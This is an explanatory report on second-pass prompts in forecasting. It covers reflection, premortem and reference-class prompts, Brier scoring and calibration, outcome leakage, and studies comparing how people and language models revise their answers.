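# Second-Pass Prompts: Which Change a Forecast for the Better and Which Only Restate It

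## What a second pass is and how forecasts are scored

A second pass is a request to re-examine a judgment with the first answer in view. The request can be made to a person or to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. In forecasting, the judgment is usually the probability that an event will happen, so anyone can later check whether the second pass moved that probability closer to the outcome.

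The wording of the request varies a lot. A generic reflection prompt asks the forecaster to check or reconsider the first answer without specifying what to think about. A contrastive prompt names something to compare with that answer, such as its opposite or a group of similar past cases.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give a question that can serve as an example. It dates from July 1, 2026, and asks whether the first estimate of growth in UK gross domestic product (GDP) for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settles the matter with its release of August 13. Suppose that a forecaster answers 80%. The second pass could then take any of these forms:

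| Request | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Generic reflection | "Check your forecast, consider whether you missed anything, and give your final probability." |
| Consider the opposite | "List reasons why growth might come in at 0.6% or lower, then give your probability again." |
| Premortem | "It is August 14 and your forecast has turned out wrong. Explain what happened, then give your probability again." |
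| Best case first | "Describe the quarter if everything goes as well as it can, then give the probability you realistically expect." |
| Reference class | "In what share of past quarters did the first growth estimate beat the previous quarter's? Start from that share and adjust it." |

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

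Published versions differ from these samples, sometimes in ways that change the task. The premortem in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) asks language models for two stories, one in which the event has happened and one in which it has not, so it is less one-sided than the premortem in the table. In an experiment with people by the psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, the instructions began, "First, assume that your first estimate is off the mark" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2009). Participants then looked for reasons why it might be, worked out what those reasons implied, and made a second estimate. Unlike a generic prompt, these instructions do not leave a forecaster free to conclude that nothing is wrong.

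### What happens on the second pass

A language model does not itself remember earlier requests. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, so developers normally resend the whole conversation each time, although a trial feature can store it briefly. On a second pass, the model therefore receives the question, the reply "80%" and the new request as one text, and continues from there. Developers can also insert an earlier answer that the model never gave, which is useful in experiments.

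On a second pass, the model may no longer have the reasoning behind its first answer. Many current models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. In a sample conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, questions and replies carry over to the next turn, but the hidden reasoning does not. Developers can pass it back in some settings, such as when the model is using tools. If they don't, a model asked to reflect on how it reached its forecast has the 80% figure and must reconstruct the rest.

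This process adds no new information about UK growth unless a user supplies it or the model fetches it with a tool such as a search engine. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) studied the case where no new information is added. People and language models answered a task, then received the same task again with an earlier response, which they could keep or revise. The researchers write the second answer as a draw from p(y | x, ŷ₁), where x is the task and ŷ₁ is the earlier response. They argue that conditioning on ŷ₁ cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the truth, because it adds no outside information.

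That argument is about information and leaves open whether a forecaster could make better use of what it already has. The people in the experiment received no new facts either, yet they improved, while the models on the whole did not. The prompt's text, which is all a model has to go by, presented the earlier response as another annotator's even when it was the reviser's own.

Models also tend to keep their first answer when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with the first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". The second request also included advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. Across these conditions, their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer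 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no advice, the model never changed its answer.

Mere copying does not seem to explain this. In a further test, which asked which of two numbers is even, the researchers planted a wrong first answer. The model dropped the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answers. These were factual questions with two options, whereas a probability can move by a few points, so a rate of zero on such questions does not mean that forecasts would stay the same.

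People, unlike models, remember their first answer even when no one shows it to them, and they often remember some of their reasons. To let some of that memory fade, researchers have asked the same people the same questions again three weeks later. Waiting has no effect on a model that receives no further training, but starting a fresh conversation removes its first answer entirely. Kumaran and colleagues point out that no experiment on people can do this.

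### Advice before the first answer

Much of the evidence on language models comes from single-pass instructions, which give the model advice along with the question and ask for only one forecast. All 38 prompts in the first experiment of Schoenegger and colleagues worked this way, including those for the premortem and for base rates. Their "metacognition" prompt asks for a prediction and, in the same message, asks the model to reflect on how it arrived at that prediction. Their "self-critique" prompt comes closest to a second pass, since it asks the model to reason, review its reasoning and correct its answer within one reply. But the researchers scored only the final figure, comparing it with the same model's forecast for the same question under a plain control prompt.

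A single-pass comparison can show that advice helps a model forecast, but not how often the advice would overturn a good first answer, because there is no first answer to revise. It also leaves out the model's tendency to stay close to a number it can already see. A premortem could therefore help as a single-pass instruction and do nothing as a second pass, or the reverse, and only testing the second pass can show which is true.

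The line between a first and a second pass is less clear with models that reason before they reply. OpenAI describes them as considering several approaches first, so a single reply may already contain some revision that the experimenter never sees.

### The Brier score and calibration

A reply to any of these prompts can be articulate and name risks that the first answer ignored, yet still end on the same 80%. Such a reply only restates the first forecast. An equally articulate reply can move to 90% when the event is not going to happen, which makes the forecast worse. We need outcomes and a scoring rule to tell which forecasts improved, because a good critique can accompany a worse forecast.

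The usual rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose growth is 0.5%, so the event does not happen. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If a second pass had moved it to 60%, the score would have been 0.36, an improvement of 0.28. If growth had been 0.7%, the event would have happened, and the same revision would have worsened the score from 0.04 to 0.16.

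As Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, note, the rule is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. A little algebra shows why. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. The move from 80% to 60% therefore improves the expected score only if the true probability is below 70%.

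This is also why the result of one question is weak evidence of whether a revision was sound. If the true probability was 75%, the revision was a mistake that made the expected score worse by 0.02. But there was still a 25% chance that the event would not happen, in which case the revision would improve the score by 0.28.

Real effects are small compared with this kind of luck. In the first experiment of Schoenegger and colleagues, all but two of the 37 treatment prompts changed the mean Brier score by less than 0.02, while the differences on single forecasts had a standard deviation of around 0.1. With that much spread, it takes about 400 independent forecasts for an average gain of 0.01 to reach two standard errors. The researchers had around 390 forecasts for most prompts, but these were not fully independent, because four models answered the same 100 questions and their answers to each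 question were scored against the same outcome.

A Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which analyzes 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that a constant forecast can do far better than that when most events in a set do not happen. If one event in ten happens, always saying 10% scores 0.09. For a second pass, the natural baseline is the first pass on the same questions. Forecasts still have room to improve, since the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026, with access to search, removed only about 31% of the squared error of a constant 50% forecast.

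Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives the example that about 70% of questions forecast at 70% should resolve to Yes. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

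Calibration and the Brier score can disagree. If half the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% for every event that happens and 10% for every one that does not is too timid, with a calibration error of 0.1, but has a better Brier score of 0.01. A second pass that only makes all forecasts bolder or more cautious can change calibration without better distinguishing the events that will happen from those that will not.

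Confidence can also rise during a forecast without accuracy improving. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities of forecasting agents as they did their research. On questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, one agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score got slightly worse, going from 0.176 to 0.183. Another agent, trained with a different method, improved its score from 0.200 to 0.160 on the same benchmark. Both agents were gathering evidence as they went, so neither is a pure case of a second pass, but the first agent's results show that a rise in confidence can't replace scoring the forecast.

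### Questions the model cannot already know

These scores measure forecasting skill only if the forecaster does not already know the answer. A language model learns from text collected up to its training cutoff, so it may recall the result of a question that resolved before then. Developers' stated cutoffs are only a rough guide. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though they acknowledge that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They recommend using the model's release date as the safe bound.

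Even partial leakage of the outcome can distort a forecast's score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift from the forecast that would have been made without it toward the actual outcome. If the shift covers a fraction w of the distance, the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w), so covering half the distance gives 75% of the improvement that full knowledge would give. In the GDP example with growth of 0.5%, a halfway shift moves the first forecast from 80% to 40%, which lowers its score from 0.64 to 0.16. It moves the revised forecast from 60% to 30%, which lowers its score from 0.36 to 0.09. The gain from the second pass therefore shrinks from 0.28 to 0.07. Leakage could also make a second pass look better than it is, if the second request brings out a memory of the outcome that the first did not.

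Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff does not solve the problem. Zhang and Stadie ran that check on five leading models, and four failed even though every question resolved after the cutoffs. The reason is probably harmless, since models have more information about the months close to the end of their training data and forecast them better. *WorldReasoner* (2026) filters more strictly, excluding a question for any model whose cutoff came after the question opened, because text from that period may hint at the answer. The cleanest test is still to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for them to resolve, which can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues note.

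## How to tell an informed revision from other changes

Even when the forecaster could not have known any of the outcomes, a better Brier score on the second pass may not be due to the prompt. The forecaster might have given a different answer anyway, or might have become less confident about every question, which helps anyone who started out overconfident. Separating these explanations requires exact definitions and more comparisons than the one between first and second answers.

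### Five kinds of change

A restatement adds text but leaves the judgment unchanged. Suppose that, in a premortem on the 80% forecast for UK growth, the forecaster writes that 0.6% is an unusually high bar, that one bad month would be enough to miss it, and that early estimates are unreliable, then concludes, "My forecast remains 80%." These objections are serious, but listing them doesn't show that the forecast survived a hard test. The reply is a restatement whether the forecaster ignored the objections or had already allowed for those risks, and in the second case 80% was the right number to repeat.

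A model can even agree that its answer is wrong and still keep it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee measured how often models opened their reply with a phrase such as "You're right" but kept a correct answer. On one question set, the rate was 80% for OLMo-2 7B and zero for Qwen3-4B.

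When an answer changes at random, the new answer is no more accurate on average than a fresh answer to the same question. Suppose that on many questions like the one about UK growth, a model answers 60% half the time and 80% the other half. A researcher follows up only the cases where the answer was 80% and the event did not happen. A second answer drawn in the same way lowers the average Brier score in those cases from 0.64 to 0.50. The whole gain comes from selecting cases where the first answer happened to be the worse of the two, so it doesn't show that the model learned from its mistakes.

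Rescaling moves every forecast toward or away from 50% by the same rule, whatever the question. One such rule multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 0.39, 90% becomes 70%, 80% becomes 63% and 60% becomes 54%. Rescaling is hard to recognize when a model writes a different, well-argued critique of each of these three forecasts and arrives at exactly these numbers. Each critique is specific to its question, but a reader could calculate the revisions from the first answers alone.

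A false reversal replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This definition suits questions with right and wrong answers but is awkward for probabilities. Suppose a forecast falls from 55% to 45% and the event then happens. If anything above 50% counts as a yes, this is a false reversal, although it worsens the Brier score by only 0.10. A fall from 90% to 55% is not a false reversal, yet it worsens the score by 0.19. For forecasts, the change in score is therefore a better guide than a count of reversals.

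An informed revision improves accuracy by more than random change and rescaling can explain. It can be hard to recognize because it may make calibration worse. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events 70% each and seven happen. Calibration is perfect, and the Brier score is 0.21. On the second pass, the forecaster raises five of them to 95%, all of which happen, and lowers the other five to 65%, of which two happen. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.15, but the Brier score improves to 0.15. No rule that uses only the first answers could have separated the events this way, because those answers were identical. Ten events are too few to rule out luck, but the same pattern over several hundred would be strong evidence of an informed revision.

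One batch of revisions can contain several of these kinds of change. A second pass may improve a set of answers overall and still include many false reversals, so the next step is to count both the improvements and the false reversals.

### Accounting for right-or-wrong answers

Let a be the first-pass accuracy, h the share of correct answers that the second pass overturns, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy then changes by

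Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

and the second pass helps only if (1 − a)r exceeds ah. At a = 0.8 and h = 0.1, it overturns 8 correct answers in every 100 questions. Only 20 answers were wrong to begin with, so it has to repair more than 8 of those 20, which means that r must exceed 0.4. The requirement becomes much stricter as the first pass improves:

| First-pass accuracy | Repair rate needed when h = 0.1 |
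|---|---|
| 50% | above 10% |
| 70% | above 23% |
| 80% | above 40% |
| 90% | above 90% |
| 95% | impossible |

If more than about 91% of the first answers are correct, a second pass with this rate of false reversals would introduce more errors than it fixed, even if it corrected every original mistake. The next section reports the rates researchers have measured in models.

Lee solves the same equation for accuracy and gets a break-even point of r/(r + h). On a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B's first-pass accuracy was 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74.2%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the challenge, as the formula requires. With 500 questions, though, Lee could not rule out a small gain in the long run.

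*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if h and r stay constant from round to round, repeated revision makes accuracy converge on the same quantity, r/(r + h), wherever it starts. With h = 0.1 and r = 0.4, a model that starts at 60% rises toward 80%, and one that starts at 90% falls toward it. The predicted curves closely matched the accuracy of eight models, all now old, over five rounds of revision.

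A net change near zero can result from very different behavior. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested two models on 1,319 school math problems. One had 533 correct answers both before and after revision. It fixed no wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones, because the procedure kept the old answer unless the model explicitly changed it. The other ended with four fewer correct answers, after fixing 27 wrong answers and changing 31 correct ones to wrong ones.

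Some answers appear to have been corrected only because the second reply states an answer that the scoring software can find. The software usually marks a reply as wrong if it finds no final answer in the text. If the first reply runs out of space and the second states the correct answer, this counts as a correction even if the model's reasoning led to the same answer both times. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from changes between two readable answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were fairly common, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes of answer. In five small tests on two much larger models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from changes between readable answers. A forecasting study runs the same risk whenever a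 reply leaves out the probability.

### Accounting for probabilities

A similar condition holds for forecasts. Suppose that the second pass moves a forecast by d from its first value p, and that o is again the outcome. Expanding the squares shows that the average Brier score improves only if

2 × mean of d(o − p) > mean of d²

The left side is positive when a forecast moves toward the outcome, and for a move of a given size it is largest where the first error was large. The right side is a penalty for any move. If a second pass adds ten points to some forecasts and subtracts ten from others regardless of the outcomes, the left side averages zero and the score gets worse by 0.01. An entirely fresh answer avoids this penalty on average, because its random error replaces that of the first answer instead of adding to it.

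A revision can meet this condition without any insight into particular events. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and seven happen, the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. Moving all ten forecasts to 70% lowers it to (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. That improvement of 0.04 is more than twice the size of most prompt effects in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, even though the forecaster still can't tell which three events won't happen.

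A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the gain comes from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains a short derivation of it:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the terms, we group forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the overall frequency, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency, which the forecaster cannot change. The table adds a third set of forecasts, which moves five events to 80% and five to 60%. Four of the events at 80% happen, and three of those at 60%.

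| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| All ten at 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Five at 80%, five at 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

A prompt that produced the third set would improve the score by 0.05. A mechanical rule that turned every 90% into 70% would produce 0.04 of that improvement, so only the remaining 0.01 required telling one event from another. A prompt therefore needs to be compared with such a rule as well as with the first pass.

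Researchers have to fit the recalibration rule on other questions, because a rule fitted on these ten events would use the fact that seven of them happened, which the forecaster could not know. A common choice is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. If a prompt only matches the recalibrated first pass, it is just a slower way to rescale. It can still be useful to someone who has no resolved questions to fit a rule on.

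With real data, the decomposition may not show where a gain came from. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), the researchers set a rule in advance for attributing any gain to either recalibration or the content of notices available at the time. Reliability improved slightly more than resolution, so under the rule the gain was attributed to recalibration. But the difference was far smaller than the error from grouping the forecasts into bins, and the researchers concluded that their data could not separate the two explanations.

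The size of a revision also doesn't show whether it was informed or random. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a forecaster who has to predict whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The forecaster starts at 25% and moves to 0% or 50% after learning the result of the first toss. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one makes the same moves. Only comparing the forecasts with the outcomes over many rounds shows which forecaster had learned something.

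### What a fair test needs

A test of a second-pass prompt needs four controls, each of which removes a different explanation for a better score.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A fresh answer to the same question, with the first answer out of view | Random change, including gains from following up unlucky answers |
| A second pass of equal length with neutral wording | Gains that any second request would bring, or that come from writing more |
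| Mechanical recalibration of the first pass, fitted on other questions | Rescaling |
| Enough resolved questions, with the same ones in every condition | Luck in which events happened |

A fresh answer shows what the prompt has to beat, but it lacks both the first answer and the new instruction, so comparing it with a second pass can't separate their effects. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes this problem in its own experiment, which gave the self-correction prompt only after a first reply in the same conversation. The paper suggests adding a condition that puts the question and the instruction together in a new conversation. Comparing that condition, which this report calls a single-pass instruction, with the second pass would show how much the result depends on having the first answer in view.

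Reply length needs its own control because it can change the result. When Lee allowed Qwen3-4B at most 96 tokens (fragments of text) to respond to the challenge, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance. With 1,024 tokens on the same questions, accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A premortem calls for a longer reply than "check your answer" does, so a comparison between them could easily measure the effect of length instead of the effect of the prompts.

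Neutral wording is hard to achieve. Zhang compared five instructions on the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. But that instruction told models, "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question," which favors keeping the answer. If a prompt encourages more changes than its control, that may be the only difference between them, so it is worth reporting repairs and reversals separately, as Zhang did.

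Detecting a gain of 0.01 can take about 400 independent forecasts, as shown earlier. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a difference of 0.009 between two models was distinguishable from chance with about 1,500 questions, but differences of 0.004 on somewhat smaller sets were not. Asking each question several times is no substitute for more questions, because every answer is scored against the same outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They drew five forecasts for each of 965 questions, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's five forecasts together.

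### Written reasons and what the numbers can show

The reasons a model writes may not be what changed its forecast, so reading a critique cannot establish why the forecast changed. Lee's experiments give some support to this concern. Lee could partly predict which correct answers Qwen3-4B would abandon when challenged, using the model's confidence and measurements of its internal activity taken before the challenge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.84, compared with 0.80 for confidence alone. So some of what determined whether the model changed its answer was in place before it wrote any reasons for doing so. Giving the same model more room to write also changed the results considerably, so the writing affected the answer, though not necessarily through the reasons it gave.

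People's explanations deserve similar caution, including those of the researchers who design the interventions. Satopää and colleagues analyzed a forecasting tournament in which some participants had been trained in probabilistic reasoning. The training was meant to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates, but among people working alone, less noise improved the Brier score by 6.2%, less bias improved it by 0.8%, and better information did not improve it. A second-pass prompt could also work by reducing noise. The result would count as an informed revision under the definition here if it beat both a fresh answer and recalibration, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new. Averaging several fresh answers also reduces noise, as a later section explains.

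The numbers allow some conclusions whatever the text says. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 for probabilities on the candidate answers to 4,975 reasoning problems. The models then received outside evidence, such as scores from a verifier, and gave their probabilities again. The researchers found that the revisions roughly followed one formula:

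log q̃(i) = α(log q(i) + log b(i)) + c

Here q(i) is the first probability of candidate i, b(i) is the weight of the evidence for it, q̃(i) is the revised probability, and c is a constant that makes the revised probabilities sum to 1. If α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the first probabilities by the evidence. If α is above 1, the revision exaggerates both. The pooled estimate of α was 1.16, and the formula accounted for about three quarters of the variation. With two candidates at 80% and 20% and evidence that favors neither, an α of 1.16 alone would move the first to 83%.

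On problems not used for fitting, a single rule for adjusting confidence reduced the error in predicting revisions by 17% relative to a simple baseline, compared with 23% for the full formula. Forecasts were also worse in the setting with the higher α, with a Brier score of 0.30 at an α of 1.26 and 0.18 at an α of 1.03. The settings also differed in their evidence, so Farmer and colleagues do not claim that exaggeration caused the worse forecasts.

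The value of α depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In a separate analysis of the baseline prompt, the median estimates were 0.84 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4, which would mean the models revised too little. In a small test on 30 problems, α was about 1.06 when calculated from GPT-5.2's stated probabilities and 0.80 when calculated from probabilities taken from its word-by-word output. α is therefore safer to treat as a description of one procedure than as a trait of a model. The researchers likewise treat the probabilities as outputs and make no claim about inner beliefs.

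Other tests check whether revisions could be rational without using outcomes. Someone who expects to be more confident after further thought should be more confident now, so the first forecast should not predict the direction of the change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from 2024 and 2025, using another model to judge the belief expressed at each step of their reasoning. In 51 of 54 step-by-step reasoning setups, beliefs that started higher tended to rise further. On forecasting questions, setups with more predictable changes also had worse Brier scores. Random change can't easily explain the upward pattern, because when a model answers afresh, an unusually high first answer tends to be followed by a lower one.

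Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, the expected squared change in the probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A move from 80% to 60% has a squared change of 0.04, but uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.24. One such move proves nothing, but a habit of them suggests that the first forecasts were too confident, judged by the forecaster's own later ones. In an earlier draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

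Passing these tests doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate, since one who repeats every number passes perfectly. Once the questions resolve, a researcher can test whether the revisions were informed. The first step is to fit the common rule that best predicts second answers from first answers, then calculate each question's residual, the part of the second answer that the rule doesn't predict. Fresh answers show how large the residuals would be by chance. If the second-pass residuals point toward the outcomes more reliably than those from fresh answers, the revisions are informed, whatever reasons the forecaster gave.

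## Asking a model to reflect or check its answer

The simplest second-pass prompt tells the model to check its answer, without further guidance. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve on reasoning problems and could become less accurate. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the gains in earlier work had depended on information about which answers were wrong. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, and many now check their work without being asked. Newer studies measure how often such checks change an answer and whether the changes do better than chance.

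### Reflection inside a single reply

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait, let me check" and continues for many more lines before it replies. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this extra work achieves, using 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from fairly easy problems to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

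The researchers gave another language model the problem and the numbered lines of the working, and asked it to mark every line that states an answer or leaves only a trivial step to reach one. This model only has to recognize what the question asks for, not solve the problem. A program then compared each marked answer with the correct one. People checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% to be properly extracted. The researchers counted the text between one marked answer and the next as a reflection.

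More than 90% of the reflections ended on the same answer as before, right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there was more to correct.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because a reflection that follows a correct answer has nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue therefore removed about a fifth of the errors it made when stopped, but it used many more tokens, since stopping saved about 30% of them.

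Reflections were also useful as training material. The researchers took worked solutions with at least six successive answers and made six versions, cut off after the first through sixth answers. They then trained two small models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions show several approaches to the same problem, which helps a model solve new problems on the first attempt. Training on more examples of corrected mistakes did not make the models better at correcting their own. A model that writes a lot of reflection may therefore be more accurate because of its training, even if the reflection in a particular reply does little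 to improve that answer.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 into 17 categories, such as checking earlier work, explaining the cause of an error and changing strategy. Most of the reflective steps were plain checks, and far fewer explained what had gone wrong. After reaching a first answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. Another model, QwQ, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

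The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning at that answer and asked for a fuller reflection, with instructions and examples covering why the attempt failed, what would have happened with a different choice, and how to change strategy. With this prompt, the models solved 43 of the 62 problems.

This is encouraging for prompts that specify what to think about, but Chen and colleagues tested only answers they knew to be wrong. The test therefore can't show how many correct answers the same instructions would overturn, and it didn't compare the results with fresh attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 87% of the AIME problems in the main data. At that accuracy, the break-even formula given earlier implies that repairing 69% of the wrong answers would bring no net gain if the prompt also overturned a little over 10%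 of the correct ones.

Some of this may be changing with newer models. In MiniMax-M2, which the researchers added later, checking steps were more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, but explanations of errors remained rare.

### When a second attempt succeeds by chance

A model that tries again has another chance to succeed, whatever it writes between attempts. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) studied this in *Illusions of reflection*, using a task with many possible solutions but strict rules. They asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

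Each model produced four questions in each of eight sessions. A valid question had to be clear, not be too hard, have a single correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and not repeat a question from the published tests. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. People who checked a sample agreed with these verdicts only moderately, with a score of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

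For each failed question, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441. It could not have fallen, because the models retried only failed questions and the valid ones kept their pass. The models also received the judges' verdicts on which questions had failed, and a forecaster has no such feedback before the outcome is known.

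Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gain largely to chance, mainly because the models kept making the same mistakes. Of the 120 initial failures they could categorize, 97 (80.8%) led to another failure of the same kind. Some repetition is expected when one kind of error is common, so they calculated how often it would occur if second-attempt failures were drawn at random from the observed mix. The expected rate was 74.7%, but the models repeated the original kind of error in 85.4% of all failed retries.

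A plain retry also did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation, did better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Models marketed for their reasoning showed no advantage over the others. In one session, o4-mini reasoned that a riddle about lily pads was not part of any such test, although it is a standard item. On the second attempt, it defended the riddle and submitted it again.

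A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the improvement in only one of the task's two versions. If every retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, the overall pass rate would have risen to 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.41 without any learning, which is close to the actual 0.441. When models had to invent questions, the rate rose from 0.172 to 0.281, slightly less than the 0.31 expected from chance. When they had to find existing trick questions that were not on the test, it rose from 0.289 to 0.602, well above the expected 0.49. Something other than luck probably helped in that version, possibly the verdicts, since a model told that its riddle has failed can pick a different one.

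### The same second pass for people and models

Tao and colleagues left out such verdicts and gave people and models the same two-pass task on three datasets. One had 908 film reviews, and the task was to estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. Another had 709 mathematics questions, each with an answer already selected, and the task was to choose which of four lines of reasoning best matched that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events in a text. Between 10 and 15 people without special expertise and five language models worked on each dataset. The table shows first and second passes for the people and three of the models.

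| Task | People (average) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 1.59 → 2.06 | 1.76 → 2.02 | 1.79 → 1.94 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 83.0% → 88.0% | 82.9% → 81.5% | 80.1% → 78.7% | 94.8% → 95.3% |
| Order of events, accuracy | 38.2% → 40.0% | 53.6% → 54.8% | 52.8% → 52.8% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. They had more room to improve on film ratings, since their first estimates were worse than those of every model. The mathematics task is a fairer comparison because people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started almost level. People gained five points on it, while the model lost more than one.

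To put accuracy and squared error on one scale, the researchers express each change in bits of information. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the gain is

ΔI = log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of ten repeated runs that give the correct answer on the first and second pass. A rise from 50% to 80% is a gain of 0.68 bits. For ratings, the measure is half the base-2 logarithm of the first squared error divided by the second. By this formula, the figures in the table give people a gain of 0.14 bits on film ratings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a loss of 0.18. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure adds no evidence beyond the scores themselves. On the mathematics task the models' values were close to zero, and on film ratings all five were clearly negative.

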